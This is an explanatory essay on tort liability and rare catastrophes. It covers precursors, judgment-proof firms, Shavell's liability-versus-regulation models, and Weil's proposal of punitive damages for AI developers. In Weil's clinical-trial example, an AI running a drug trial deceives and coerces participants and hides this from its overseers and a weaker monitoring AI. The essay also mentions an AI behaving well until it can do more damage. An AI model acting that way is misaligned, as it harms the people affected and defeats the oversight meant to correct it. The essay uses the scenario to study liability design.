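# Whether liability deters rare catastrophes that have no smaller precursors

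## What liability is and what a precursor is

Legal liability is an obligation to answer for harm, usually by paying the person who suffered it. The payment compensates the victim, and the prospect of paying should make people more careful. This second effect is much less clear when the harm would be enormous, is very unlikely in any given year, and has no smaller accidents of the same kind before it. The problem is familiar from nuclear plants and chemical works, and lawyers now also raise it about advanced AI.

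One imaginary business sells a ladder that injures ten people a year. If each of them wins $100,000, the company pays a million dollars every year, and an engineer who wants a stronger hinge can compare its cost with damages the company already knows it pays. Another imaginary business runs a plant that might fail once in a thousand years, ruining the surrounding region and causing $20 billion in damage. Its expected liability (the probability that a firm will have to pay damages, multiplied by the amount it would pay) is $20 million a year, twenty times the ladder maker's, so on paper the plant's owner has far more reason to take care.

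The paper figure assumes that the owner has $20 billion. A firm with much less is judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay the damages a court would award. The figure also assumes that somebody knows the probability. Suppose the plant has run for thirty years without a failure. That record would occur 74 per cent of the time if the plant's chance of failing each year were one in a hundred, 97 per cent of the time if it were one in a thousand, and almost always if it were one in ten thousand. Thirty years without a failure therefore do little to distinguish plants whose risks differ a hundredfold, and the manager, the judge and the insurer all have the same uninformative record. Lack of money and lack of knowledge can each lead a firm to take too little care, but correcting one does not correct the other.

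### How a damages claim works

Most such payments are governed by tort law, which in the United States is mainly state law that judges have built up case by case. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists deterrence as one of tort law's three purposes, alongside compensation and punishment. The most common claim is for negligence, which means the defendant took less than reasonable care. The claimant has to prove four things: that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that it breached the duty, that she suffered an injury the law recognises, and that the breach caused the injury. To prove causation, she must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that the link between them is direct enough. A defendant is typically liable only for injuries it could reasonably have anticipated, so the owner of a plant that has never failed has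 a more promising defence than a maker of ladders that often break.

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it caused even if it was careful. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the examples of rubble from a neighbour's blasting and a bite from a neighbour's pet tiger. Courts apply strict liability only to "abnormally dangerous" activities and, in a modified form, to defective products. According to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, judges deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous consider how large its risks are, how far care can reduce them, how common the activity is and how much good it does. Judges are reluctant to add new activities to this category.

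A claimant who wins receives compensatory damages, which is money to make up for the harm. Someone with $3,000 of property damage would receive $3,000, plus compensation for any pain and suffering. If the defendant behaved outrageously, a court may add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss and are meant to punish or deter. Statutes and the US Constitution limit punitive damages.

Liability follows an accident, but it affects conduct beforehand because firms anticipate it. Under a negligence rule, a precaution makes an injury less likely and also makes a court less likely to find the firm careless if an injury happens anyway. Under strict liability, the firm pays for injuries even if it was careful, so it has a reason to look for precautions beyond those that a regulator or a court would demand. As van der Merwe and colleagues point out, the parties settle the vast majority of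 viable claims, and a final judgment can take years or even decades, but the threat of a long and costly case can itself change what companies do. Firms respond to the claims they expect, which the ladder maker can estimate from last year's claims, but the owner of the plant has no past claims to use.

### No injury, no award

On 7 July 2017, an Air Canada Airbus cleared to land on a runway at San Francisco lined up instead with a parallel taxiway, where four airliners were waiting to take off. The jet came down to about 60 feet before it climbed away, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Taxiway Overflight, Air Canada Flight 759* (2018). Nobody was hurt. The board's chairman said the event "could very easily have had a catastrophic outcome", as quoted in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Crew Lack of Awareness Cited in SFO Taxiway Overflight Incident* (2018).

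The airline normally owes nothing in tort for an event like that. *Negligence Without Harm* (Adar and Perry, 2022) describes how firmly courts apply the rule that carelessness without damage gives nobody a negligence claim. Its leading example is Michael Buckley, a railway pipe fitter whose employer negligently exposed him to asbestos for three years. He showed no sign of illness, but sued over his fear of cancer and the cost of medical monitoring. In 1997 the US Supreme Court rejected both claims. Oregon's Supreme Court likewise rejected the claim of a smoker who alleged a raised risk of lung cancer but no cancer. A federal appeals court gave the example of speeding, which is "wrongful, but not tortious, if no one is injured". French and German law also require harm, although they arrange liability for fault quite differently.

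The harm requirement can be partly avoided. Many American courts let a person recover for emotional distress if the defendant's carelessness put her in physical danger, even if it left her unhurt, and a passenger on that taxiway might have tried this. But the damages would depend on her fright, whereas a deterrent should make the defendant pay for the risk of a collision. Adar and Perry want to abolish the harm requirement and let people sue over an unreasonable risk itself, for an injunction or for damages based on the risk. They describe this as a challenge to "an almost universal convention", which indicates how far the law is from adopting it.

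The requirement of an injury therefore makes little practical difference to the ladder maker. But it allows the plant's owner to run the plant carelessly for decades, endangering a whole region, and owe no damages until an accident causes more harm than the owner can pay for.

### Precursors, near misses and warning shots

A precursor is an earlier, smaller event with the same causes as a possible catastrophe. Safety engineers often use the word more broadly. The US National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) includes all "conditions, events, and sequences that precede and lead up to accidents", even earthquakes and hurricanes. That definition suited the workshop behind the report, which covered several industries. For liability, the shared causes are essential, because a firm that pays for or studies a small accident reduces the larger danger only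 if the remedy for the small accident also helps prevent the catastrophe.

Some regulators define a precursor numerically. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains how analysts use a model of an American reactor to estimate how close an event, such as a failed safety system or an unplanned shutdown, came to damaging the core. The event generally counts as a precursor if the estimated probability of core damage, or the increase in that probability, is at least one in a million. If it is at least one in a thousand, the event is a "significant precursor" and the agency reports it to Congress. This method requires a good model of how the plant can fail. In new technologies, as the National Academy of Engineering committee warned, a precise definition may be impossible. A threshold set too high then misses dangerous events that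 nobody anticipated, while one set too low produces so many false alarms that the dangerous events are hard to pick out.

A near miss is a precursor that did little or no harm. A note on terms for the same workshop describes it as an almost complete progression towards an accident, where one further event would have caused the accident. The National Academy of Engineering calls this "a particularly severe precursor". Flight 759 fits this description exactly. Legal writing about AI sometimes uses the phrase differently. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) uses "near miss" for cases in which somebody suffered harm that the defendant could afford to pay for (compensable harm, for short), and the same conduct also risked something far worse. A near miss in Weil's sense therefore has a claimant who can sue, which the engineers' kind usually lacks.

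A warning shot is a precursor that people notice and take as evidence of the larger risk. Usage varies here too. The EA Forum's *Warning shot* entry reserves the term for an actual global catastrophe that raises concern about later ones. Both uses require people to notice the event. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 essay that doubts whether AI will provide a useful one, sets out conditions that have little to do with how dangerous the event was. It has to come early enough, make an impression, happen suddenly, surprise people, and have a cause they can identify. The essay compares two cyberattacks. The 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, did not reach the pipeline's controls, but it led to queues for petrol and the White House became directly involved. The 2015 attack on Ukraine's electricity distributors was technically more sophisticated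 and cut power to about 230,000 people for a few hours, but it left little impression outside the security profession.

### Three ways to have no useful warning

There may be no precursors at all, because the system works until it fails completely. *Preparing for a warning shot* notes that early arguments about AI safety often relied on the assumption that matters would go from apparently fine to lost in one short step, and judges that assumption weaker now. People who study industrial accidents tend to doubt that any accident completely lacks precursors. One contributor to the National Academy of Engineering volume writes that probably every serious accident has had a precursor, in some sense of the word. But after a disaster almost any oddity in the logbook can pass for a precursor, and a precursor that people can recognise only afterwards doesn't help a firm decide how much to spend on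 safety.

A firm may also have many small accidents whose causes differ from those of a catastrophe. BP's refinery at Texas City exploded on 23 March 2005. The Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) gives the toll as 15 killed and 180 injured. A panel under James Baker later examined BP's American refineries and, in a statement quoted by CBS News, found that the company had "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign that its processes were safe. The Department of Energy (2007), sharing the lesson with its own sites, wrote of "a false sense of confidence". Handrails and gloves reduce falls and cut hands, but they do not keep flammable liquid inside a tower. Small accidents of this sort can be frequent, well recorded and expensive without helping a company judge its risk of an explosion.

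In other cases precursors occur, but nobody notices them or acts on them. Foam from the external fuel tank struck the space shuttle on 65 of the 79 missions for which there were usable photographs. The shuttle kept returning safely, and engineers gradually came to treat the strikes as normal, until one pierced *Columbia*'s wing in 2003. On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood their approach instructions for Dulles Airport, near Washington, descended too early and flew into a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. They reported it and United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

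Carelessness only partly explains why precursors are missed. The National Academy of Engineering committee, which recounts both cases, observes that such events are inherently ambiguous. Reasonable people can see the same foam strike as a sign of danger, because something went wrong, or as a sign that the safeguards work, because no accident followed. Outsiders also can't distinguish a firm that has no precursors from one that doesn't record them.

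### Two channels

Precursors could affect the care a firm takes by informing people that the risk is real. A small failure can reveal a way of failing that no one had modeled, and a series of them shows whether a plant is getting safer or more dangerous. Safety engineers value near misses because they provide this information without harming anyone.

The other channel is a charge that someone has to pay before the catastrophe, while there is still time to reduce the danger. This channel has stricter requirements for the precursor, which must injure somebody who can sue and win. It must also share its causes with the catastrophe, or the charge will lead the firm to fix the wrong thing. Ordinary compensatory damages cover only the small harm that occurred, so Weil proposes adding punitive damages that reflect the larger harm that could have occurred.

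Flight 759 provided information but created no tort liability. Information and liability can also interfere with each other. After an accident, claimants can often obtain written reports of precursors as evidence, and proof that a company knew of a problem and did nothing can increase what it owes. The National Academy of Engineering committee found that some organisations therefore hesitate to set up formal reporting and rely on word of mouth. In those organisations, the prospect of liability for a catastrophe discourages keeping the records that would show how likely it is.

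Liability for a precursor can influence a firm before any precursor has happened, provided the firm expects one. In the discussion beneath *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, his summary of the proposal, Weil concedes that liability can deter large incidents only where smaller and likelier ones accompany them, and says this depends on whether "the key decision-makers" expect the smaller ones to be rare. Managers who foresee a string of costly small accidents have a reason to take care before the first of them. If they foresee none, the only liability they have to consider is for the catastrophe itself.

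## When the threat of damages deters a rare catastrophe in theory

Liability for the catastrophe alone can be enough to make a firm careful, and the standard economic model of accidents shows how. A firm spends x dollars a year on precautions, its probability of causing a disaster in that year is p(x), and the disaster would do harm worth H. Spending more lowers the probability, though each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. The total cost to society is

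x + p(x)H

and the best level of care is the x that makes this sum smallest. At that point the last dollar of precaution prevents one dollar of expected harm.

Under strict liability, if the firm can pay H in full and expects a court to make it do so, the sum above is also the firm's own cost. The firm then minimises that cost by choosing the level of care that is best for everyone. The formula does not include earlier accidents. The firm has to know how p(x) falls as it spends more, but it could learn that from engineering analysis and component tests instead of an accident record.

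Suppose a plant that spends x million dollars a year on precautions has a yearly chance p(x) = 0.001·e^(−x/100) of causing a disaster, and the harm H would be $1 trillion. Without precautions, the risk is 1 in 1,000 a year and the expected harm is $1 billion a year. The yearly cost of precautions plus expected harm, in millions of dollars, is x + 1,000·e^(−x/100). Setting its derivative to zero gives e^(x/100) = 10, so the best level of spending is 100·ln 10, or about $230 million a year. This cuts the yearly risk to 1 in 10,000 and the expected harm to $100 million, for a total cost of about $330 million a year.

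A firm with a trillion dollars could run this plant for fifty years at that level of care and have a 99.5 per cent chance of never paying damages. It would still spend the $230 million every year, because the possible award is large enough to justify the expense despite its low probability. So a firm that is solvent, well informed and patient enough to care about losses decades away would take precautions without a smaller accident to prompt it.

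Strict liability also leads such a firm to build the plant, or keep it open, only if it earns more than $330 million a year, which is what the plant costs society. And it lets the firm fit its precautions to its own circumstances. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), the economist Steven Shavell contrasts this with a regulator who cannot observe each firm's risk and has to set one standard for all of them. The safer firms then spend too much on precautions and the more dangerous ones too little.

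### A firm that cannot pay

Summers (1983), in *The Case of the Disappearing Defendant*, and Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyzed liability when the harm exceeds what the firm owns. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 award as a $30,000 one, because that is all he can lose. For the same reason, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars in damage.

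In the model, the firm's assets A replace H, so the firm minimises x + p(x)A. For the trillion-dollar disaster, a firm with assets between $100 billion and $1 trillion spends 100·ln(A/100,000) a year, with both spending and A in millions of dollars.

| Firm's assets | Yearly spending on care | Yearly risk of disaster | Yearly cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $230 million | 1 in 10,000 | $330 million |
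| $600 billion | $179 million | 1 in 6,000 | $346 million |
| $300 billion | $110 million | 1 in 3,000 | $443 million |
| $100 billion or less | nothing | 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion |

The firm in the bottom row has $100 billion to lose, but the first million dollars of precaution lowers the yearly risk by only about 1 in 100,000. That reduction is worth $1 million to the firm, so it just breaks even on the first million and loses money on every later one. Shavell proved more generally that under strict liability, a firm takes no care when its assets are below some threshold, and above it, care rises with assets. The threshold depends on how much the first precautions cost relative to the risk they remove, so even a poor firm would use a free checklist that halved the risk.

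Once the harm exceeds the firm's assets, any further increase doesn't affect the firm's decision. The $100 billion firm would behave the same way if the disaster cost $200 billion or $20 trillion. It would also run the plant too readily, because its expected liability is only $100 million a year. It operates whenever the plant earns more than that, even though the plant's expected cost to society is ten times as much.

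Better information would not help with this problem. A firm with $100 billion that knew the risk exactly would still spend nothing to reduce it, so a precursor that only revealed the risk would not change the firm's behaviour. A payment due before the disaster, while the firm still had the money, could change its behaviour.

Shavell's 1986 article considers several other remedies. A court could hold a parent company or the shareholders liable, which also puts at stake the assets of people who may be able to control the firm. The threat of prison could deter managers who would not be deterred by the loss of the firm's assets. The state could also admit only firms with enough assets to cover the worst case, but this rule excludes firms that could easily pay the expected cost of their activity. In the worked example, a firm whose expected harm, with proper care, is $100 million a year would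 have to hold a trillion dollars in assets. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) compares that rule with compulsory insurance, which improves care when insurers can observe it.

### Negligence under the same cap

Negligence gives a firm with limited assets a stronger reason to take reasonable care than strict liability does. A firm that takes reasonable care is not liable under negligence, whereas under strict liability care only makes the firm less likely to have to pay damages.

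Suppose a court treats spending $230 million a year on precautions as reasonable care for the plant. A firm that complies pays only that. A firm that doesn't comply minimizes its total cost by spending $100·ln(A/100,000) million a year on precautions, which leaves it with $100 million a year in expected liability. Complying is cheaper once the firm has about $368 billion. Under strict liability, a firm that size would spend only $130 million on precautions, so the negligence rule adds $100 million of care. Only a firm with the full trillion would spend $230 million under strict liability. The firm with $300 billion spends less than $230 million on precautions under either rule, because failing to comply with the negligence standard costs it a total of $210 million a year.

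The advantage of negligence over strict liability depends on how courts treat causation. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005), in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, point out that a careless firm can escape liability by showing that the accident would have happened even if it had been careful. At the example plant, the risk is 1 in 1,000 with no precautions and 1 in 10,000 with the best precautions, so one in ten of a careless firm's disasters would have happened anyway. If courts could identify those cases and excuse the firm from them, a careless firm would expect to pay less in damages. In this example, the advantage of negligence would then vanish, because every firm with less than a trillion dollars would take the same care as it does under strict liability.

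To apply negligence, a court also has to decide what reasonable care is, which requires knowing p(x). Suppose the court has no record of similar accidents and sets the standard at $150 million. The $300 billion firm now complies, because carelessness would cost it $210 million, and spends $40 million more than it would under strict liability. But the trillion-dollar firm cuts its spending from $230 million to $150 million. Under strict liability, the court only has to establish who caused the harm and how large it was, and the firm decides what precautions to take. A lack of precursors is therefore a bigger problem for negligence than for strict liability when the firm understands the plant better than the court does.

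Firms that meet the negligence standard also pay for none of the harm that remains. Even if the standard is correct, a trillion-dollar firm will run the plant if the plant earns $231 million a year, although it costs society $330 million.

### When firms with limited assets take too much care

Some firms that cannot pay for the harm take more care than is best for society. Beard proved this in 1990, as Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan recount. The calculations so far assumed that spending on precautions leaves the firm's assets intact, as Shavell did to keep his model simple. That assumption fits precautions such as attention and effort. But if the firm pays for precautions with money that victims could later claim, its owners would have lost that money anyway whenever a disaster bankrupts the firm. When the probability of a disaster is one in three, a dollar of care therefore costs the owners only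 about 67 cents on average.

Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2006), in *When will judgment proof injurers take too much precaution?*, examine when this discount causes excessive care. The discount equals the probability of the disaster, so it is almost zero for rare disasters. At a risk of 1 in 10,000, a dollar of care costs the owners 99.99 cents. In the worked example, the firm would now minimise x + p(x)(A − x). It would spend too much only if it had between $999.9 billion and $1 trillion left after paying for its precautions, and then by at most $10,000 a year. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that strict liability produces more care than negligence when care costs money. In this example, that difference also comes from the discount and is just as small.

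Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest identify another reason for excessive care, one that doesn't weaken as the probability of disaster falls. Precautions can make a disaster either less likely or smaller. A firm that would lose everything anyway gains nothing from making the disaster somewhat smaller, so it may spend its money on preventing the disaster instead.

Suppose an emergency system costing $20 million a year would halve the harm, to $500 billion. Society's best plan is to install it and spend $161 million on prevention. A firm with $600 billion in assets does slightly better by skipping the system and spending $179 million on prevention, $18 million more than in the best plan. Society's yearly cost is then $346 million instead of $281 million. The system is worth nothing to a firm with $300 billion, because a $500 billion disaster would ruin it just as a trillion-dollar one would. So in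 theory, there is little reason to expect limited assets to make firms safer in this class of accident, and some reason to expect these firms to neglect containment, evacuation plans and other measures that work after a disaster has begun.

### When a solvent firm still takes too little care

#### Wrong beliefs about the risk

A firm multiplies the probability of a catastrophe by the amount it could lose, so underestimating the probability has the same effect as having fewer assets. A trillion-dollar firm that believes its plant is ten times safer than it is behaves like a firm with $100 billion and takes no precautions. A firm with $300 billion takes none if it underestimates the probability by a factor of three. Overestimating the probability has the opposite effect and can make up for a lack of assets. In Shavell's 1983 model, the same is true of firms that misjudge how large the harm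 would be.

A firm whose only evidence is thirty years without a disaster can easily misjudge its yearly risk by a factor of ten. Tracking precursors gives it much better evidence. Suppose that one precursor in fifty turns into a disaster. A plant with a yearly disaster risk of 1 in 1,000 then has a 5 per cent chance of a precursor each year, and a plant with a risk of 1 in 10,000 has a 0.5 per cent chance. The chance of thirty years without a precursor is only 21 per cent at the dangerous plant but 86 per cent at the safe one, so the absence of precursors is useful evidence of safety. To use this evidence, the firm needs to notice precursors when they happen and know roughly how many occur for each disaster.

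The firm must also know which precautions work. It could estimate the overall risk correctly and still spend $230 million on the wrong valves. A precursor can show which safeguard failed and which one held, information that an estimate of the overall risk doesn't contain. People can also misjudge rare events even when they have good evidence, a problem that experimenters have studied in the laboratory.

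#### Managers who will have left

A trillion-dollar company can pay for the disaster, but the people who set its safety budget cannot, and most of them will have left before it happens. A manager who eliminates all precautions at the example plant and stays for five years has a 99.5 per cent chance of leaving before a disaster, compared with 99.95 per cent for a manager who takes the best precautions. The careless manager also reports $1.15 billion more in profit over the five years, so a board that judges managers by results will promote her.

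Suppose the manager receives 1 per cent of the plant's yearly profit. Each dollar of precaution then costs her one cent, and she will choose the right level of care only if a disaster would cost her $10 billion, which is 1 per cent of the harm. She would spend nothing on precaution unless she stood to lose at least $1 billion. Few managers have that much, so the decision-maker is in effect judgment-proof even though the company is not.

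The shareholders could correct this by tying pay to good measures of risk, or by withholding bonuses for many years. They could measure risk by counting precursors if one is likely to occur during a manager's term. If precursors occur about once every twenty years, most managers who serve five years will never see one. A manager who loses money whenever a precursor is recorded also has a reason to keep it out of the records, so the measure works only if someone else keeps them.

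#### Expected rescue by the government

Owners may expect the state to step in if a disaster threatens to bankrupt the company. Trout (2025), who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, calls this charity hazard in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* and lists it among the distortions that insurers might correct. If the owners of the trillion-dollar firm expect the government to absorb all losses beyond $300 billion, they will spend $110 million on care, as if $300 billion were all they had.

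Legislators sometimes promise such relief in advance. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan cite the US Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which limited the liability of an onshore facility to $350 million. Owners are probably more likely to expect an unplanned rescue when the disaster is larger, because a government can let a small firm fail more easily than one that supplies a region's electricity. Helping the victims need not weaken deterrence if the government then recovers the money from the company and lets the shareholders lose everything, but it is hard to make owners believe that it will.

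A precursor may weaken or strengthen owners' expectation of government help, but does not remove it. Owners have some reason to doubt that a government will help after a large accident if it refused to help after a small one, and more reason to expect help if it gave it before.

#### Causation that nobody can prove

A firm that can afford the damages may still never pay them, because the victims cannot show who harmed them. Shavell's 1983 model includes a probability q that the victims sue, and the firm minimises x + p(x)·q·min(H, A), where min(H, A) is the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets. If the trillion-dollar firm expects an even chance of paying, it spends $161 million on care. Shavell's example is lung cancer, which could come from a workplace, from medical X-rays or from no identifiable source. Victims also rarely sue over harm that appears only after many years or is spread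 thinly across many people.

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan separate this problem from a lack of assets because the two can call for different remedies. Unlike a firm facing ruin, a firm that expects to escape half of its liability still gains something from making a disaster smaller. Courts could in principle restore its incentive by doubling the award. But for a trillion-dollar harm, a doubled award would deter only a firm with $2 trillion, so in this class of accident, firms' limited assets soon restrict the remedy for unprovable causation.

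Investigators can study a small precursor accident while the equipment and witnesses survive. If a later disaster has the same causes, victims who can obtain the findings can use them to explain how it happened.

#### Courts that no longer function

Some catastrophes would leave nobody able to sue or no court able to enforce a judgment. Weil calls the danger of such harm uninsurable risk. For these outcomes q is zero, so even a firm with unlimited money expects to pay nothing. Its owners would suffer too, which gives them some reason to be careful, but they would weigh only their own losses, a tiny fraction of the total.

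A precursor might convince the owners that they are in danger themselves, but a court still could not enforce liability after the catastrophe. The law therefore has to impose any charge for this kind of harm before it happens.

### Choosing between liability and regulation

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) sets out four considerations for choosing whether to control a risk by making firms pay for harm afterwards or by telling them beforehand what to do. They are whether firms or the authorities know more about the risk, whether firms could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

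The chance that those responsible could not pay damages, and the chance that they would escape being sued, both strongly favour regulating rare catastrophes. A rule that requires a precaution applies to poor and rich firms alike, whether or not anyone could later prove causation. Shavell's examples of risks that exceed the assets of the people responsible include hotel fires, dam collapses, explosions, nuclear accidents and widespread exposure to carcinogens such as asbestos.

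Liability costs less to run than inspection, because courts act only after harm occurs, while inspectors must be paid every year. This hardly matters for the example plant, because even an expensive inspectorate could be worth having if it achieved the best care. Moving a $100 billion firm from no care to the best care would save society $670 million a year. For a $300 billion firm, the saving would be $113 million.

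Knowledge is the hardest of the four to apply. Shavell thinks firms usually know most about ordinary accidents, and asks how much an authority could know about the chance that a tree in his backyard will damage his neighbour's garage. A plant's operator likewise knows its equipment and staff better than any regulator, but it can learn little from normal running about a failure it has never had. A regulator can combine the records of many operators. If a hundred similar plants each had a yearly disaster risk of 1 in 1,000, there would be only a 5 per cent chance of thirty years without a disaster at any of them. At 1 in 10,000, the chance would be 74 per cent. One plant's record could not distinguish those risks as well. The comparison fails if the plants differ in ways that affect the risk, or if the technology is so new that few plants exist.

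Shavell's 1983 model also covers a regulator who knows something about the risk that firms do not. In the model, regulation then does better than liability if the harm is much greater than firms believe. Shavell notes that the regulator may not be able to solve this problem by publishing what it knows, because some information is too complex or technical to convey easily. When the information is easy to convey, publishing it would improve firms' own decisions, but it would not solve the problem of firms that lack the money to pay damages.

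A regulator with no precursors to study will also make mistakes, but in the worked example it can set the required level of care far from the ideal and still improve on liability alone. For the $300 billion firm, any requirement between $110 million and about $429 million a year costs society less than liability alone. If the firm has $100 billion or less, almost any requirement below $1 billion is an improvement. These ranges assume that the firm spends the required money on precautions that work. A regulator who misunderstands how the plant fails could require the right amount of spending without reducing the risk. Having complied, the firm would have no further reason to look for the real danger unless it was still liable.

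For that reason Shavell generally favours using both regulation and liability. The rules set a minimum, and liability induces the firms that present greater risks to exceed it. In his example, firms' accidents would do between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. If each firm has $80,000 in assets and victims sue 90 per cent of the time, liability alone does better than the best uniform standard, and a combination does better still. The regulator can then lower the standard from about $86 of care to $70, because most firms exceed it anyway. If each firm has $60,000 and victims sue half the time, liability adds nothing, because no firm takes more care than the standard requires.

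In that last case, a firm whose accident would do the full $100,000 of harm expects to pay 30 per cent of it. The $300 billion firm bears the same share of a trillion-dollar disaster. Liability gives such a firm a reason to take more care than the rules require only if they require less than $110 million of care. For a firm with $100 billion, liability for the disaster itself gives no reason to take more care than the rules require, however lax they are.

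## Charging for catastrophic risk when a smaller harm occurs

A charge due before the disaster could still influence the $100 billion firm at the example plant. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes such a charge for AI developers. When an AI system causes compensable harm in a way that could easily have become an uninsurable catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe the developer risked. This would, in his words, "pull forward" the liability that no court could enforce after the catastrophe.

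A court could treat a chemical plant the same way, because the mechanism can apply to any technology, provided that a precursor injures somebody.

### The clinical trial

Weil's recurring example, told most fully in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky new drug. The system cannot recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. It hides this from the people in charge and from a weaker AI system assigned to monitor it. The participants fall seriously ill and sue.

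The argument depends on what the developers could have known when they deployed the system. They presumably believed it would do what they wanted, and they were wrong. They also had no good reason to expect that one bad drug trial would reveal their mistake. A system with more ambitious goals, or a better understanding of its situation, might have behaved well until it could do far more damage.

Suppose 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so compensatory damages come to $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of an uninsurable catastrophe, with average harm of $1 trillion. The expected harm is 0.2 per cent of $1 trillion, or $2 billion. Divided among the 100 participants, this gives each of them $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000 in compensation.

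She receives 201 times what she lost, which might tempt other people to get themselves injured. Weil suggests paying part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund, which would reduce that temptation without changing the developer's incentive.

### How the formula divides the damages

Weil sets out the calculation in a post, *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. One plaintiff's share of the punitive damages, S, is

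S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

N is the expected harm from all the uninsurable catastrophes that the defendant's conduct risked. CP is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages and CT is the total compensable harm, so CP/CT is her share of that total. In the clinical trial, N is $2 billion and CP/CT is one hundredth, which gives $20 million if the last fraction equals one.

That last fraction compares elasticities. EP measures how far the uninsurable risk falls when the defendant takes precautions against this plaintiff's injury. The elasticity is 1 if precautions that halve her expected harm also halve the uninsurable risk, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10 per cent. EA is the average elasticity over all the compensable harms.

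Suppose the same system also sent out wrong bills, causing another $10 million of harm, and the elasticity is 1 for the deception and 0.2 for the billing mistakes, an average of 0.6. The deceived participants would share $1.67 billion in punitive damages, and the people with wrong bills would share $333 million. Without the elasticity term, each group would get $1 billion. The term therefore gives the developer a stronger reason to prevent the deception, which is more closely related to the larger danger.

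Because the fraction is relative, it affects how the damages are divided among plaintiffs but not the total. If every compensable harm had an elasticity of 0.01, each plaintiff's fraction would be 1 and the developer would still owe $2 billion, even though preventing those harms would hardly reduce the danger. Weil describes a stricter test in the discussion under *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, where he would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways of preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the uninsurable risk. The developer in this example would owe very little under the stricter test, so a court would have to choose between the two.

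N is the hardest quantity to estimate. Weil defines it as the estimate a reasonable person would have made when the developer trained or deployed the system, using the information the developer had or should have had. He suggests testing the system for each route to catastrophe that evaluators can think of. They would use one set of tests to estimate the chance that the system can follow the route, and another to estimate the chance that it would if it could. If those chances were 1 in 50 and 1 in 1,000, and the catastrophe would do $1 trillion of harm, that route would add $20 million to N. The sum over all the routes is a lower bound on N, since the evaluators may have missed some.

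### How common the smaller harm has to be

Weil wants developers to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause. Whether they can depends on how often the smaller harm occurs. Suppose the catastrophe has a yearly probability p and would do harm H, and the smaller harm has a yearly probability q. The firm pays punitive damages only in the years when the smaller harm occurs, so each award has to be about pH/q. If the firm can pay at most A, the award is collectable only when

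pH/q ≤ A, which is the same as q/p ≥ H/A.

The smaller harm must therefore be at least H/A times as likely as the catastrophe. This derivation and the calculations that follow are not Weil's, but he has stated the same condition in round numbers. He wrote that if there are 1,000 warning shots for every uninsurable catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount. With only 10 warning shots per catastrophe, he thought punitive damages were unlikely to make developers guard against the most extreme risks.

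At the example plant, p is 0.1 per cent without precautions, H is $1 trillion and A is $100 billion. H/A is ten, so the smaller harm must have at least a 1 per cent chance of occurring each year. The table assumes that nobody could collect anything after the catastrophe, and that precautions reduce both risks in the same proportion.

| Yearly chance of the smaller harm | Award needed | What the firm can pay | Expected yearly charge without precautions | Yearly spending on care |
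|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | $10 billion | $10 billion | $1 billion | $230 million |
| 1 per cent | $100 billion | $100 billion | $1 billion | $230 million |
| 0.1 per cent | $1 trillion | $100 billion | $100 million | nothing |

In the top two rows, the scheme leads a firm that would otherwise take no precautions to spend $230 million, the best amount for society. The effect weakens gradually down the table and disappears in the bottom row. At 0.3 per cent, the firm behaves as if it had $300 billion to lose in the catastrophe, and spends $110 million.

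The damages in the middle row would be hard to impose, because a jury would have to award everything a $100 billion company owned for an accident that might have done $10 million of harm.

The required ratio of smaller harms to catastrophes rises with the size of the catastrophe. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, Weil said he understood that current insurance policies top out at around $10 billion, although his article assumed that firms could insure up to $1 trillion. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, mentioned that American regulators value a life at about $10 million. At that value, a catastrophe that killed a million people would do $10 trillion of harm. There would have to be 1,000 smaller harms for each such catastrophe if the defendant could pay $10 billion, or ten if it could pay $1 trillion. The deaths of all eight billion people would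 come to $80 quadrillion, which would require 80,000 smaller harms even if the defendant could pay $1 trillion.

### Whether Weil's formula allows for this

The formula adjusts for q if CT means the total *expected* compensable harm, as the post first describes it, but not under another reading. An accident with a 10 per cent chance of doing $10 million of harm has an expected harm of $1 million. The 100 participants' losses are then ten times CT, and their punitive damages total $20 billion. The developer had a 10 per cent chance of paying that, so its expected payment was $2 billion, as Weil intends.

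Later in the post, Weil writes that finding CT means estimating how much compensable harm the system has actually done. On that reading, CT is $10 million, the punitive damages total $2 billion, and before the trial the developer expected to pay only $200 million. The clinical-trial figures follow this second reading, because Weil sets the award equal to the expected harm of $2 billion. Those figures would be right only if the smaller harm had been certain.

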